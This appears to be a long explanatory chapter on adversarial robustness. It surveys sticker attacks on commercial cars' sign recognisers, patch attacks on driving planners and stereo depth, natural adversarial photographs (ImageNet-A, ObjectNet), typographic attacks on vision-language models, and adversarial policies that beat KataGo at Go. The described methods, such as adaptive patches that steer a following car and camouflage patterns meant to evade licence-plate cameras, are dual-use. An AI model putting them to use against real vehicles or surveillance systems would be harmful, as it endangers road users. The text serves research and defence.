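For several years, attacks on detectors improved, but almost nobody tried them on cars that people can buy. Two studies had each tested a single model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They chose the four from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but do not disclose which ones they tested and call them C1 to C4.

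Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks, in which stickers stop a car from recognising a sign. They used three published methods that had worked on detectors other than the ones they were designed against. These were RP2, the detector version of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. Because a car's network is secret, they computed the patterns against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on transfer. Three methods and two detectors gave six patterns for each kind of sign. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both, which makes five functions to test. The researchers drove each of the 30 combinations of pattern and function three times.

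All four cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. The patterns failed completely in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three runs of the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer to other research models.

| Function | Does the car remember a sign it no longer sees? | Patterns that hid the sign |
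|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The two successes came from RP2 computed against Faster R-CNN and SIB computed against YOLO v5. RP2's original paper reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%, so C2's stop sign function was more vulnerable to that pattern than typical research models. Wang and colleagues guess that C2's manufacturer may have tuned the function to avoid false alarms or may be using an older network. FTE failed every time, although its developers had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car with it.

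Faulty reproductions are unlikely to explain the low success rate. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the methods because none of the code was public, but their versions succeeded 60.5% to 98.7% of the time on the original research models, close to or above the published rates. Old maps can't explain it either, because the signs stood on the roof of a car park, where no map would show them.

The tests are less reassuring about attacks at normal speeds. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so each car had much longer than usual to recognise the sign. There were also only three runs, and a pattern that works half the time would fail in all three in one case out of eight. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least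 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

### Signs that a car remembers

While looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues discovered a feature they call spatial memorisation. They displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present. These cars store a sign's type and position until they pass it, whereas ordinary object tracking typically loses an object within three seconds.

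Memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a car has $k$ independent chances to recognise a sign on its approach, and an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each. A hiding attack must succeed every time, because the car needs to recognise the sign only once. An appearing attack, which makes a car see a sign where none exists, has to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^k \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

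A hiding attack must succeed at every chance, so one that succeeds 90% of the time at each of 20 independent chances works overall with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so one that succeeds 10% of the time at each of the 20 chances works with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

If the car can register a sign from one frame, twenty chances correspond to one second of video at 20 frames per second. If it needs a full second, a car at normal speed might have only five chances, and the two probabilities become 59% and 41%. The chances also aren't independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, which makes hiding easier and appearing harder than the formulas suggest.

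Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements on research models, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and a range of detection times. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames but would hide it for a whole approach only 6.6% of the time, because it worked on nearly every frame from 20 to 30 metres away but on just 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. SIB's hiding attack succeeded on about three times as many frames as its appearing attack, but over a whole approach the appearing attack's success rate was 87.6%, against 45.1% for the hiding attack.

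Even these figures may understate the danger of hiding attacks, because the calculation counts an attack as failed if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. At 30 miles per hour, a car needs about 13 metres to stop even when braking hard, so a car that first recognises a stop sign from 8 metres away cannot stop in time.

Spatial memorisation doesn't fully explain the results on the four cars. All six patterns failed on C1, which has no such memory, and C2 missed stop signs despite remembering them. The patterns may have transferred badly to most of the manufacturers' networks.

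If an attack hides an allowed sign in 90% of images, the recogniser fails its specification on 90% of those images, even if the car, which remembers signs it has already detected, misses the sign only 12% of the time. Memory makes the car safer here without making the recogniser more accurate. With false signs, memory makes the car less safe, because it preserves a mistake that would otherwise have lasted one frame. The running specification gives no protection against a poster that the network mistakes for a stop sign, because the poster contains no stop sign and so lies outside the input domain. The car may still brake for it. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that make false signs appear on the four cars.

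### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

Whether an error in one component endangers anyone depends on the components that use its output. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors pass between components, from an altered input to the failure of the whole vehicle. This chain is short in some recent designs, where a single planning network turns camera images directly into a path for the car, with no separate sign recogniser whose output another component could remember or check.

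*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on such planners using recorded drives. For the planner DiffusionDrive, the patches raised the rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. On a drive examined in more detail, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent a car off the road or the wrong way. Because the drives were recorded, the planner's mistakes could not change the later camera images.

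An attacker driving ahead of the victim can use that feedback. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the lead vehicle has a display that shows patches computed in advance to steer the car behind it along a route the attacker has chosen. The attacker's system monitors how the victim responds and switches patches accordingly, so the attack can still succeed after one badly timed patch. Both vehicles obey traffic lights and stop signs. The experiments used a simulator and a small model car, so they don't show whether the attack would work on a full-size vehicle.

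TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a Flock camera in August 2026, during the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Flock sells cameras that read licence plates, and police use such systems to search for vehicles. The pattern is meant to stop the software from registering a vehicle, though the car remains visible in the footage. Swearingen's program proposes a pattern, checks whether detection software still recognises the object and adjusts the pattern if it does. He says that the program has run about 31 million tests and can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

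Swearingen told reporters that the Las Vegas test had proved the pattern effective, but TechSpot gives no detection rates and quotes no one from Flock. If the pattern did work, the system's specification would be a poor excuse for the failure, because a system meant to detect cars on public roads can't reasonably leave out cars with unusual paint.

None of these studies or reports documents a malicious attack or an accident on a public road. Such attacks may be rare because, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can just knock it over. But attacks may also be hard to recognise afterwards, since a car that brakes for no apparent reason looks much the same whether a designed pattern or an ordinary error caused it.

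### Stripes, fences and scratched lenses

Many vehicles and robots judge distance with a stereo camera, which consists of two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. If the cameras are $B$ metres apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object whose position differs by $d$ pixels is at a distance of

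$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Finding $d$ is the difficult part. For each point in the left picture, the system looks for the shift that gives the best match in the right picture. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns interfere with this. If the stripes on an object repeat every $s$ pixels, shifts of $d$, $d+s$ and $d-s$ all match about equally well.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a camera spacing of 0.3 metres as common in self-driving cars. With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an obstacle 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the obstacle has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels also fit, and the system could place it at 15 or 7.5 metres.

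Striped objects don't always cause errors. When *DepthVanish* tested a small patch filled with a plain repeated pattern, the system estimated its distance as 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7. The edges of a small patch probably make it possible to tell the stripes apart. Attackers have found ways around this. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with a computed texture that blends it into the background, and reports that a driving system then misses obstacles and plans faulty paths.

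A group led by Sara Rampazzi found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). The group projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system of a car behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. The researchers changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and the learned models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed test site.

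The altered object can also be the camera. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. Light passing through the scratch produced a streak, and in that region the camera reported a surface about 2 metres away when the true distance was 21 metres. The sign recogniser's specification doesn't mention the lens. Its makers could require a clean, unscratched lens, but somebody would have to inspect it, because the depth readings alone may not reveal the fault.

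Depth errors can also affect a car's check that an input meets the specification. A car might use its stereo camera to check that a sign is within 50 metres. If the depth reading is wrong, the car could reject a valid sign or use the model's output for one that is too far away.

Rampazzi stresses that such errors don't require an attacker, because ordinary fences and other regularly spaced objects have repeated patterns too. An undamaged stop sign seen from 30 metres on a dry afternoon meets every condition in the specification, even with a striped fence behind it. The makers could exclude striped fences once they knew about the problem, but drivers have no control over what stands beside the road.

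## Unmodified photographs that models misclassify

Models can misclassify ordinary photographs without any attacker being involved. Researchers can find such photographs without computing a gradient, by downloading many pictures, running a model on them and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) did this in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, which gave such images their name. Researchers still test new models on the resulting collection, ImageNet-A.

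### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They wanted classes that a model should be able to tell apart, such as Persian cats and candles, rather than ones as similar as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They then downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users post and label pictures of wildlife. Very few of the dragonfly pictures remained after the filtering.

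| Step | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Remove those that two ResNet-50 models could classify | 8,925 |
| Limit repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Choose by hand | 80 |

The two versions of ResNet-50 each classified ten crops of every picture. The researchers discarded a picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were far too common among the remaining pictures, so the researchers kept at most 15 pictures for each confusion. The 1,452 remaining dragonfly pictures must therefore have received at least 97 different wrong labels. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the class list chose clear pictures that showed only one listed class. They chose 80 dragonfly pictures and could have found hundreds more with more time.

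The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, a network that had no role in the filtering, classifies about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would also get about 90% right on ImageNet-A, but this estimate is rough, and people who hadn't studied the class list might do worse.

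The researchers looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several recurring failures. Networks apply some labels too broadly, for instance by classifying bicycles and even circles as tricycles. They rely too heavily on colour and texture. They also treat an object's usual surroundings as evidence of the object, associating snow with shovels, feeders with hummingbirds and wood with nails. Other errors follow no obvious pattern. For example, classifiers labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

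### Are the photographs inside the domain?

If a model's maker specifies photographs that show one of the 200 listed classes, every picture in ImageNet-A satisfies the specification. (A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains objects from outside ImageNet's classes.) But Hendrycks and colleagues also report that ImageNet-A differs greatly from ImageNet as a distribution. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features, and the FID compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of these features in two sets of pictures:

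$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance between ImageNet's own validation and test sets is 0.99. Between ImageNet-A and either of them, it is about 50.

This figure is weak evidence for a maker who argues that the model was built for pictures like ImageNet's and that these are different. FID compares whole sets, so it can't show that any single picture is unusual. A set consisting only of failures will differ from a random sample, even if every picture in it could have come from the same source. FID also uses features from a network trained on ImageNet. If that network has the same weaknesses as ResNet-50, the pictures ResNet-50 misclassifies will tend to have unusual features for that reason alone.

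Pictures unlike ImageNet's can still be common in use. The first filter kept 8,925 of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs, or about one in nine. Some of these were probably blurred, cluttered or mislabelled, since the students had to search for clear ones. But a company that built an insect identification app on ResNet-50 would receive pictures like these every day. Its operating distribution would be the pictures users upload, which ImageNet's mostly simple close-ups would represent poorly.

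Suppose a sign recogniser is given a late-afternoon photograph of an undamaged stop sign. A tree's shadow cuts the sign in half, and the wall behind it is the same red as the sign. The photograph meets every condition in the recogniser's declared input domain, so its makers have promised a correct answer for it, even if their test set contains no such picture.

### What a score on a filtered set measures

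An accuracy of 2% on ImageNet-A doesn't mean that a model fails on 98% of photographs. The researchers selected the pictures because ResNet-50 failed on them, so the set is hard relative to that network. If a model A did the filtering, another model B's score on the result is

$$P(B \text{ is right} \mid A \text{ is wrong})$$

Suppose models A and B each classify 90% of ordinary pictures correctly. B would get 90% of A's failures right if their errors were independent, but none if they made exactly the same errors. B's score on A's failures therefore depends on both its overall accuracy and how much its errors overlap with A's.

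DenseNet-121 scores about 2% on these pictures, so its errors overlap almost completely with ResNet-50's. Hendrycks and colleagues had no guarantee of this beforehand, since in language research, examples selected because they fooled one model often failed to fool another, even a weaker one. Image networks of that period had much more in common. A ResNet-50 that the researchers trained from scratch scored 2.17%, and the much older and weaker AlexNet scored 1.77%. Because both scores are near zero, the set barely separates these two networks, even though their accuracy on ordinary pictures differs greatly.

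Criticism of filtering has come mainly from language research. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered text questions with 18 different models and found that the choice of filter could change the ranking of the tested models. Filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. People checked ImageNet-A's pictures by hand, which reduces the second problem, but the first applies in full because a filter based on another network would have produced a different set.

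Hendrycks and colleagues tried to repair a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on photographs it had misclassified. They used 80% of ImageNet-A for training, but accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. The training set had only about 30 pictures per class, so a larger collection might have helped. Still, the result suggests that the failures don't have one simple cause that a few thousand examples can correct.

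### How larger models changed the scores

The first attempts to improve on 2% had modest results.

| Model | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 trained on pictures with pieces of other pictures pasted in | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained first on about ten times as many labelled pictures | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.05% |
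| Res2Net-152, a modified design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

Much larger models, trained on billions of captioned web pictures, later classified most of the set correctly. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, April 2025) describes one family of these models. Like CLIP, they match pictures to texts, so they can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best, without special training on ImageNet. The table compares three sizes of Perception Encoder with a small version of Google's SigLIP 2. The last column gives results on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects.

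| Model | Parameters in the image network | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet, 113 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, small | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 55.0% | 73.6% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

The largest model scores higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet's ordinary validation set, but this doesn't show that the unusual photographs are easier to classify, because the two sets have different classes. The validation set has 1,000, including many similar breeds of dog, while ImageNet-A has 200 chosen to be easy to tell apart. The model's 92.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A is slightly above the rough estimate for people, but it still misclassifies about 555 photographs. Someone could also filter a new collection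 against this model, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with ResNet-50.

Size is only part of the explanation. The large model also sees more detail, because it receives pictures of 448 by 448 pixels and the small one receives 224 by 224. Training methods also matter. Using the same set of training pictures, Bolya and colleagues found that heavier random cropping, changes of brightness and saturation, and mirror images raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. The ImageNet-A photographs came from public websites, so some may also be among the billions of training pictures.

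The small Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 models have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Perception Encoder is 7.4 points ahead on ImageNet-A, but SigLIP 2 is 1.7 points ahead on ObjectNet, so which model copes better with unusual photographs depends on the test.

Progress on ImageNet-A has since slowed. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) introduces a model trained on pictures and videos from social media and compares it with others by keeping each network fixed and training only a final layer on ImageNet. The new model scores 88.9% on ImageNet-A, against 89.0% for the largest Perception Encoder, and 83.8% on ObjectNet, against 80.2%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above, which come from a different method, because the method has a large effect on the score. The developers also found that better results on academic tests did not reliably improve performance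 on the company's own tasks, such as matching advertisements to videos.

### ObjectNet, unusual poses and small rotations

Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet in 2019 as a test set of photographs that were not selected by whether a model misclassified them. They asked people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions about how to turn the object, which room to use and where to hold the camera. The dataset has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Models of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on other tests.

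Nobody selected ObjectNet's pictures for being difficult, so its scores give a fairer estimate of how often a model errs on objects in unusual positions. The largest Perception Encoder has an error rate of about 12% on the 113 shared classes and 21% when choosing among all 313. A specification such as "photographs of household objects" includes a chair lying on its side, because it doesn't restrict an object's orientation.

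In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, and turned them in every direction to find poses that neural networks misclassify. The networks mislabelled 97% of poses for objects that they recognise easily in a normal position. Some of these poses, such as a bus seen directly from below, would puzzle a person too. But Madan and colleagues' experiment with moved cameras shows that networks can also misclassify a view very close to one they get right.

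In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, also from 2019, Engstrom and colleagues applied small rotations and shifts to two-dimensional images and found many errors. Gradients did not reliably find the rotations and shifts that caused errors. Trying many combinations worked better, and is practical because only the angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift vary. Adding randomly rotated images to the training set gave fairly little protection against the worst combination.

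Newer models still have trouble with simple geometric changes. For *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine multimodal models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, from four families with public weights. Each model answered the same 869 multiple-choice questions about pictures after each of 133 alterations. Accuracy on the unaltered pictures was between 85% and 91%.

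The visual severity of an alteration was a poor predictor of how much it lowered accuracy. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Resampling or warping the image caused the largest drops, up to 34 points. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 other alterations did at their strongest setting. However, Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answers fixed, and turning an image upside down can change the correct answer to a question about which object is above another, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

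Engineers writing a specification think of daylight and dry weather because those conditions affect human drivers. They may not think of the program that resizes each picture before the network receives it, though resampling can affect the network's output more than a darker scene does. The sign recogniser's specification doesn't mention resizing, so its makers could change that program and make the recogniser less accurate without violating any of the specification's conditions.

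### Plain images that newer multimodal models misread

Several test sets from 2025 and 2026 were built to find images that people can interpret but current multimodal models can't. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* by Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) uses 200 real medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs. Half show typical anatomy and half show rare variants, such as a hand with six fingers or a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused. The questions are simple, such as how many fingers the hand has.

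| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Three medical students, average | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |

The researchers chose the images for their rare anatomy, not because a model had failed on them. The low scores are therefore a finding about the models, whereas the way ImageNet-A was built guaranteed that ResNet-50 would fail on it. Most of the errors were consistent with a model relying on typical anatomy. For hands with extra fingers, the models answered "five" 74% of the time. For patients with one fused kidney, they reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time.

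Unlike with ImageNet-A, larger models were hardly more accurate on the rare cases. In the Qwen3-VL family, going from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on typical anatomy from 71.0% to 78.0%, but on rare anatomy only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Warning the models that the image might show a rare variant usually raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points. When allowed to answer "unsure", the leading models did so for only 2.5% of the rare cases. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

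Average accuracy in deployment would hardly reveal this weakness. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, so if a program that counts kidneys on scans got 96% of those people wrong, its overall error rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. A declared input domain such as "abdominal scans of adults" includes all of these patients.

Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) built *Blind-Spots-Bench* in a similar way to ImageNet-A. In October 2025, they asked students on an AI course for questions that seemed easy for people but that the leading models of the time got wrong. After cleaning, 235 questions remained, about 43 of which include a picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 66.9% on the picture questions and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%, a gap of only three or four questions. Counting the objects in a picture was especially hard, with no model above 60%. The selection effect applies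 here too, since the students were looking for failures. Newer models answer most of the questions correctly, which suggests that many of the original failures were temporary.

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder test that uses rendered rooms instead of photographs. The model must find the odd one out among four views of a room, three of the same scene and one of a copy with a change such as a moved or turned piece of furniture. People were right 83.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of six models, was right 39.7% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. When the change was a rotated object, people scored 76.0% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 7.2%.

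The models scored far below chance because they tended to choose distractors that Cao and colleagues had deliberately added, which were unchanged views that look different because of the camera's position. The researchers also used earlier models' mistakes to refine the design, so these questions too are hard partly by selection. When they replaced the distractor with a clear frontal view in a smaller trial, GPT-6 Astra Pro found every missing object and every pair of swapped objects. It can evidently detect such changes, but has trouble telling a change in the room from a change of viewpoint.

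### Misleading written labels

Models trained on captioned pictures can misclassify a photograph because of words that appear in it, a weakness that older classifiers mostly lack. Words in a photograph often match its caption, so the model learns to use them as evidence of what the picture shows. A handwritten label that reads "dog", stuck to a cat, can make the model classify the cat as a dog. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The attacker doesn't need gradients, knowledge of the model or a special pattern.

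*Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, an April 2026 audit of 22 vision-language models by Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, includes RTA-100, a test made up of 1,000 photographs of objects in 100 categories, each with a misleading label physically attached. By the definitions used here, these are adversarial examples because someone chose the labels to cause errors, even though nobody edited the photographs. Maps of which parts of a picture influenced CLIP's answer showed the influence shifting from the object to the writing. SigLIP 2 relied less on the writing when the object was clear, but still used it when the object was hard to make out.

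Misleading words also occur by accident. A lorry that advertises oranges may be carrying furniture. If the sign recogniser is built on a model like CLIP, a billboard with the words "speed limit" behind an undamaged stop sign could make it misclassify the sign. The specification excludes neither the billboard nor the patch on the wall.

### Robustness to pixel noise and to unusual photographs

The audit also tested whether resistance to imperceptible noise carries over to natural images. Six of the 22 models were versions of CLIP hardened by a form of adversarial training. These versions scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading labels. Ordinary CLIP did better on both. Jia and colleagues describe the two groups' accuracy on standard ImageNet pictures as comparable, so a general loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, the groups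 didn't consist of matched pairs that differed only in the hardening.

Hendrycks and colleagues' earlier result supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68% and the ordinary one scored 2.17%, a difference of about 37 photographs out of 7,500. Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy, which could explain a gap this small.

One plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore non-robust features that might help it recognise an object in an odd position or against a confusing background. Jia and colleagues don't test this. They suggest only that training against artificial perturbations generalises poorly to natural variation, and recommend more varied and difficult training pictures.

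A model that classifies unusual photographs well isn't necessarily resistant to pixel noise either. Ordinary CLIP handles many natural changes well but is vulnerable to small computed perturbations, which is why researchers created the hardened versions. The sign recogniser's makers would therefore have to test for both kinds of error.

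## Legal Go positions that defeat superhuman programs

When the sign recogniser misreads a photograph, its makers can often dispute whether the photograph met the specification, because words such as "undamaged" are vague. The board game Go is a good test of whether a more exact specification would solve this problem, because its rules determine exactly which inputs are valid and programs have played it above human level for years.

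### What the rules settle

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Each player scores the points their stones occupy and the empty points in areas that touch only their stones. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. A short program can check whether a move is legal and compute who has won.

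In Hoare's terms, the precondition is exact. A legal position contains no pixel noise, and nobody has to judge whether it looks real. The correct output is harder to define, because in most positions nobody can compute the best move, and nobody expects a program always to find it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) proposes a standard called human robustness. A program fails this standard if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. Such a failure is the closest equivalent in Go to misclassifying an image whose correct label is clear to people.

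### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Most of this research concerns KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these to look ahead, and each position it examines is called a visit. The version discussed here learned by playing about 57 million games against itself, with the winner always computed from the rules. It plays like a weak professional without looking ahead, and better than the best human players at 128 visits per move.

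Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it:

1. They froze KataGo, so that it could not learn from its defeats. They could run its network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients.
2. They gave the adversary random weights and started it against an early, weak version of KataGo.
3. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
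4. They trained the adversary only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
5. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version of KataGo or let KataGo look further ahead.

The first adversary trained this way won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, using only 0.13% as much computation for training as KataGo had. It left stray stones in areas that KataGo dominated. KataGo passed as if it were far ahead, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The areas with stray stones then scored nothing for KataGo.

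KataGo lost under the computer rules, although human players would normally agree that the stray stones were lost, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. Wang and colleagues answer the possible objection that the adversary won on a technicality by noting that they had set KataGo to play by these rules, which were also among the most common in its training, and had switched off its options for human-style scoring.

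A patched version of KataGo could not pass while passing might still change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. But another adversary learned to set up positions in which the best move is to pass. The patched program had to play a stone and lost, whereas the original would have passed and won.

### The encircled group

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced an adversary with an entirely different method, which also works against the original program.

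| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary is not a strong player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

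The adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

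*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports a hypothesis from David Wu, KataGo's creator. The network may have learned to count liberties in a way that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that form a loop. If so, testers should have checked ring-shaped groups as a separate category, but nobody knew that before the attack. Hamlet and Taylor described this difficulty with testing by category.

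Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but not reliably. Researchers took ten games that it had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 1,600 visits it chose a wrong move in all ten, and with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight. In five other positions, taken from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it failed to find a correct move even with a billion visits.

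### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

People transferred the attack far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the method against several more programs.

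Unlike most imperceptible perturbations, the ring is a general pattern that a person can learn from game records and use in a new game against a program whose weights they have never seen.

### Three defences

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developers had a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, begin from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits.

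Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo that had received at least twice as much of this training, and two defences of their own. The table gives the win rates of newly trained adversaries. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary with that used to train the program it attacked.

| Defence | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative computation |
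|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 91% | n/a | n/a | 6% |
| Losing positions, to December 2023 | Ring | n/a | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Losing positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | n/a | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | n/a | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with gaps | 81% | 4% | n/a | 5% |
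| Transformer | Ring | n/a | n/a | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and this rule blocks the recapture. KataGo makes this blunder even though one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in most games, provided it could look ahead a little, but it still lost to new ones. The attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. The network did not generalise across these differences, although a person who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend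 against the others.

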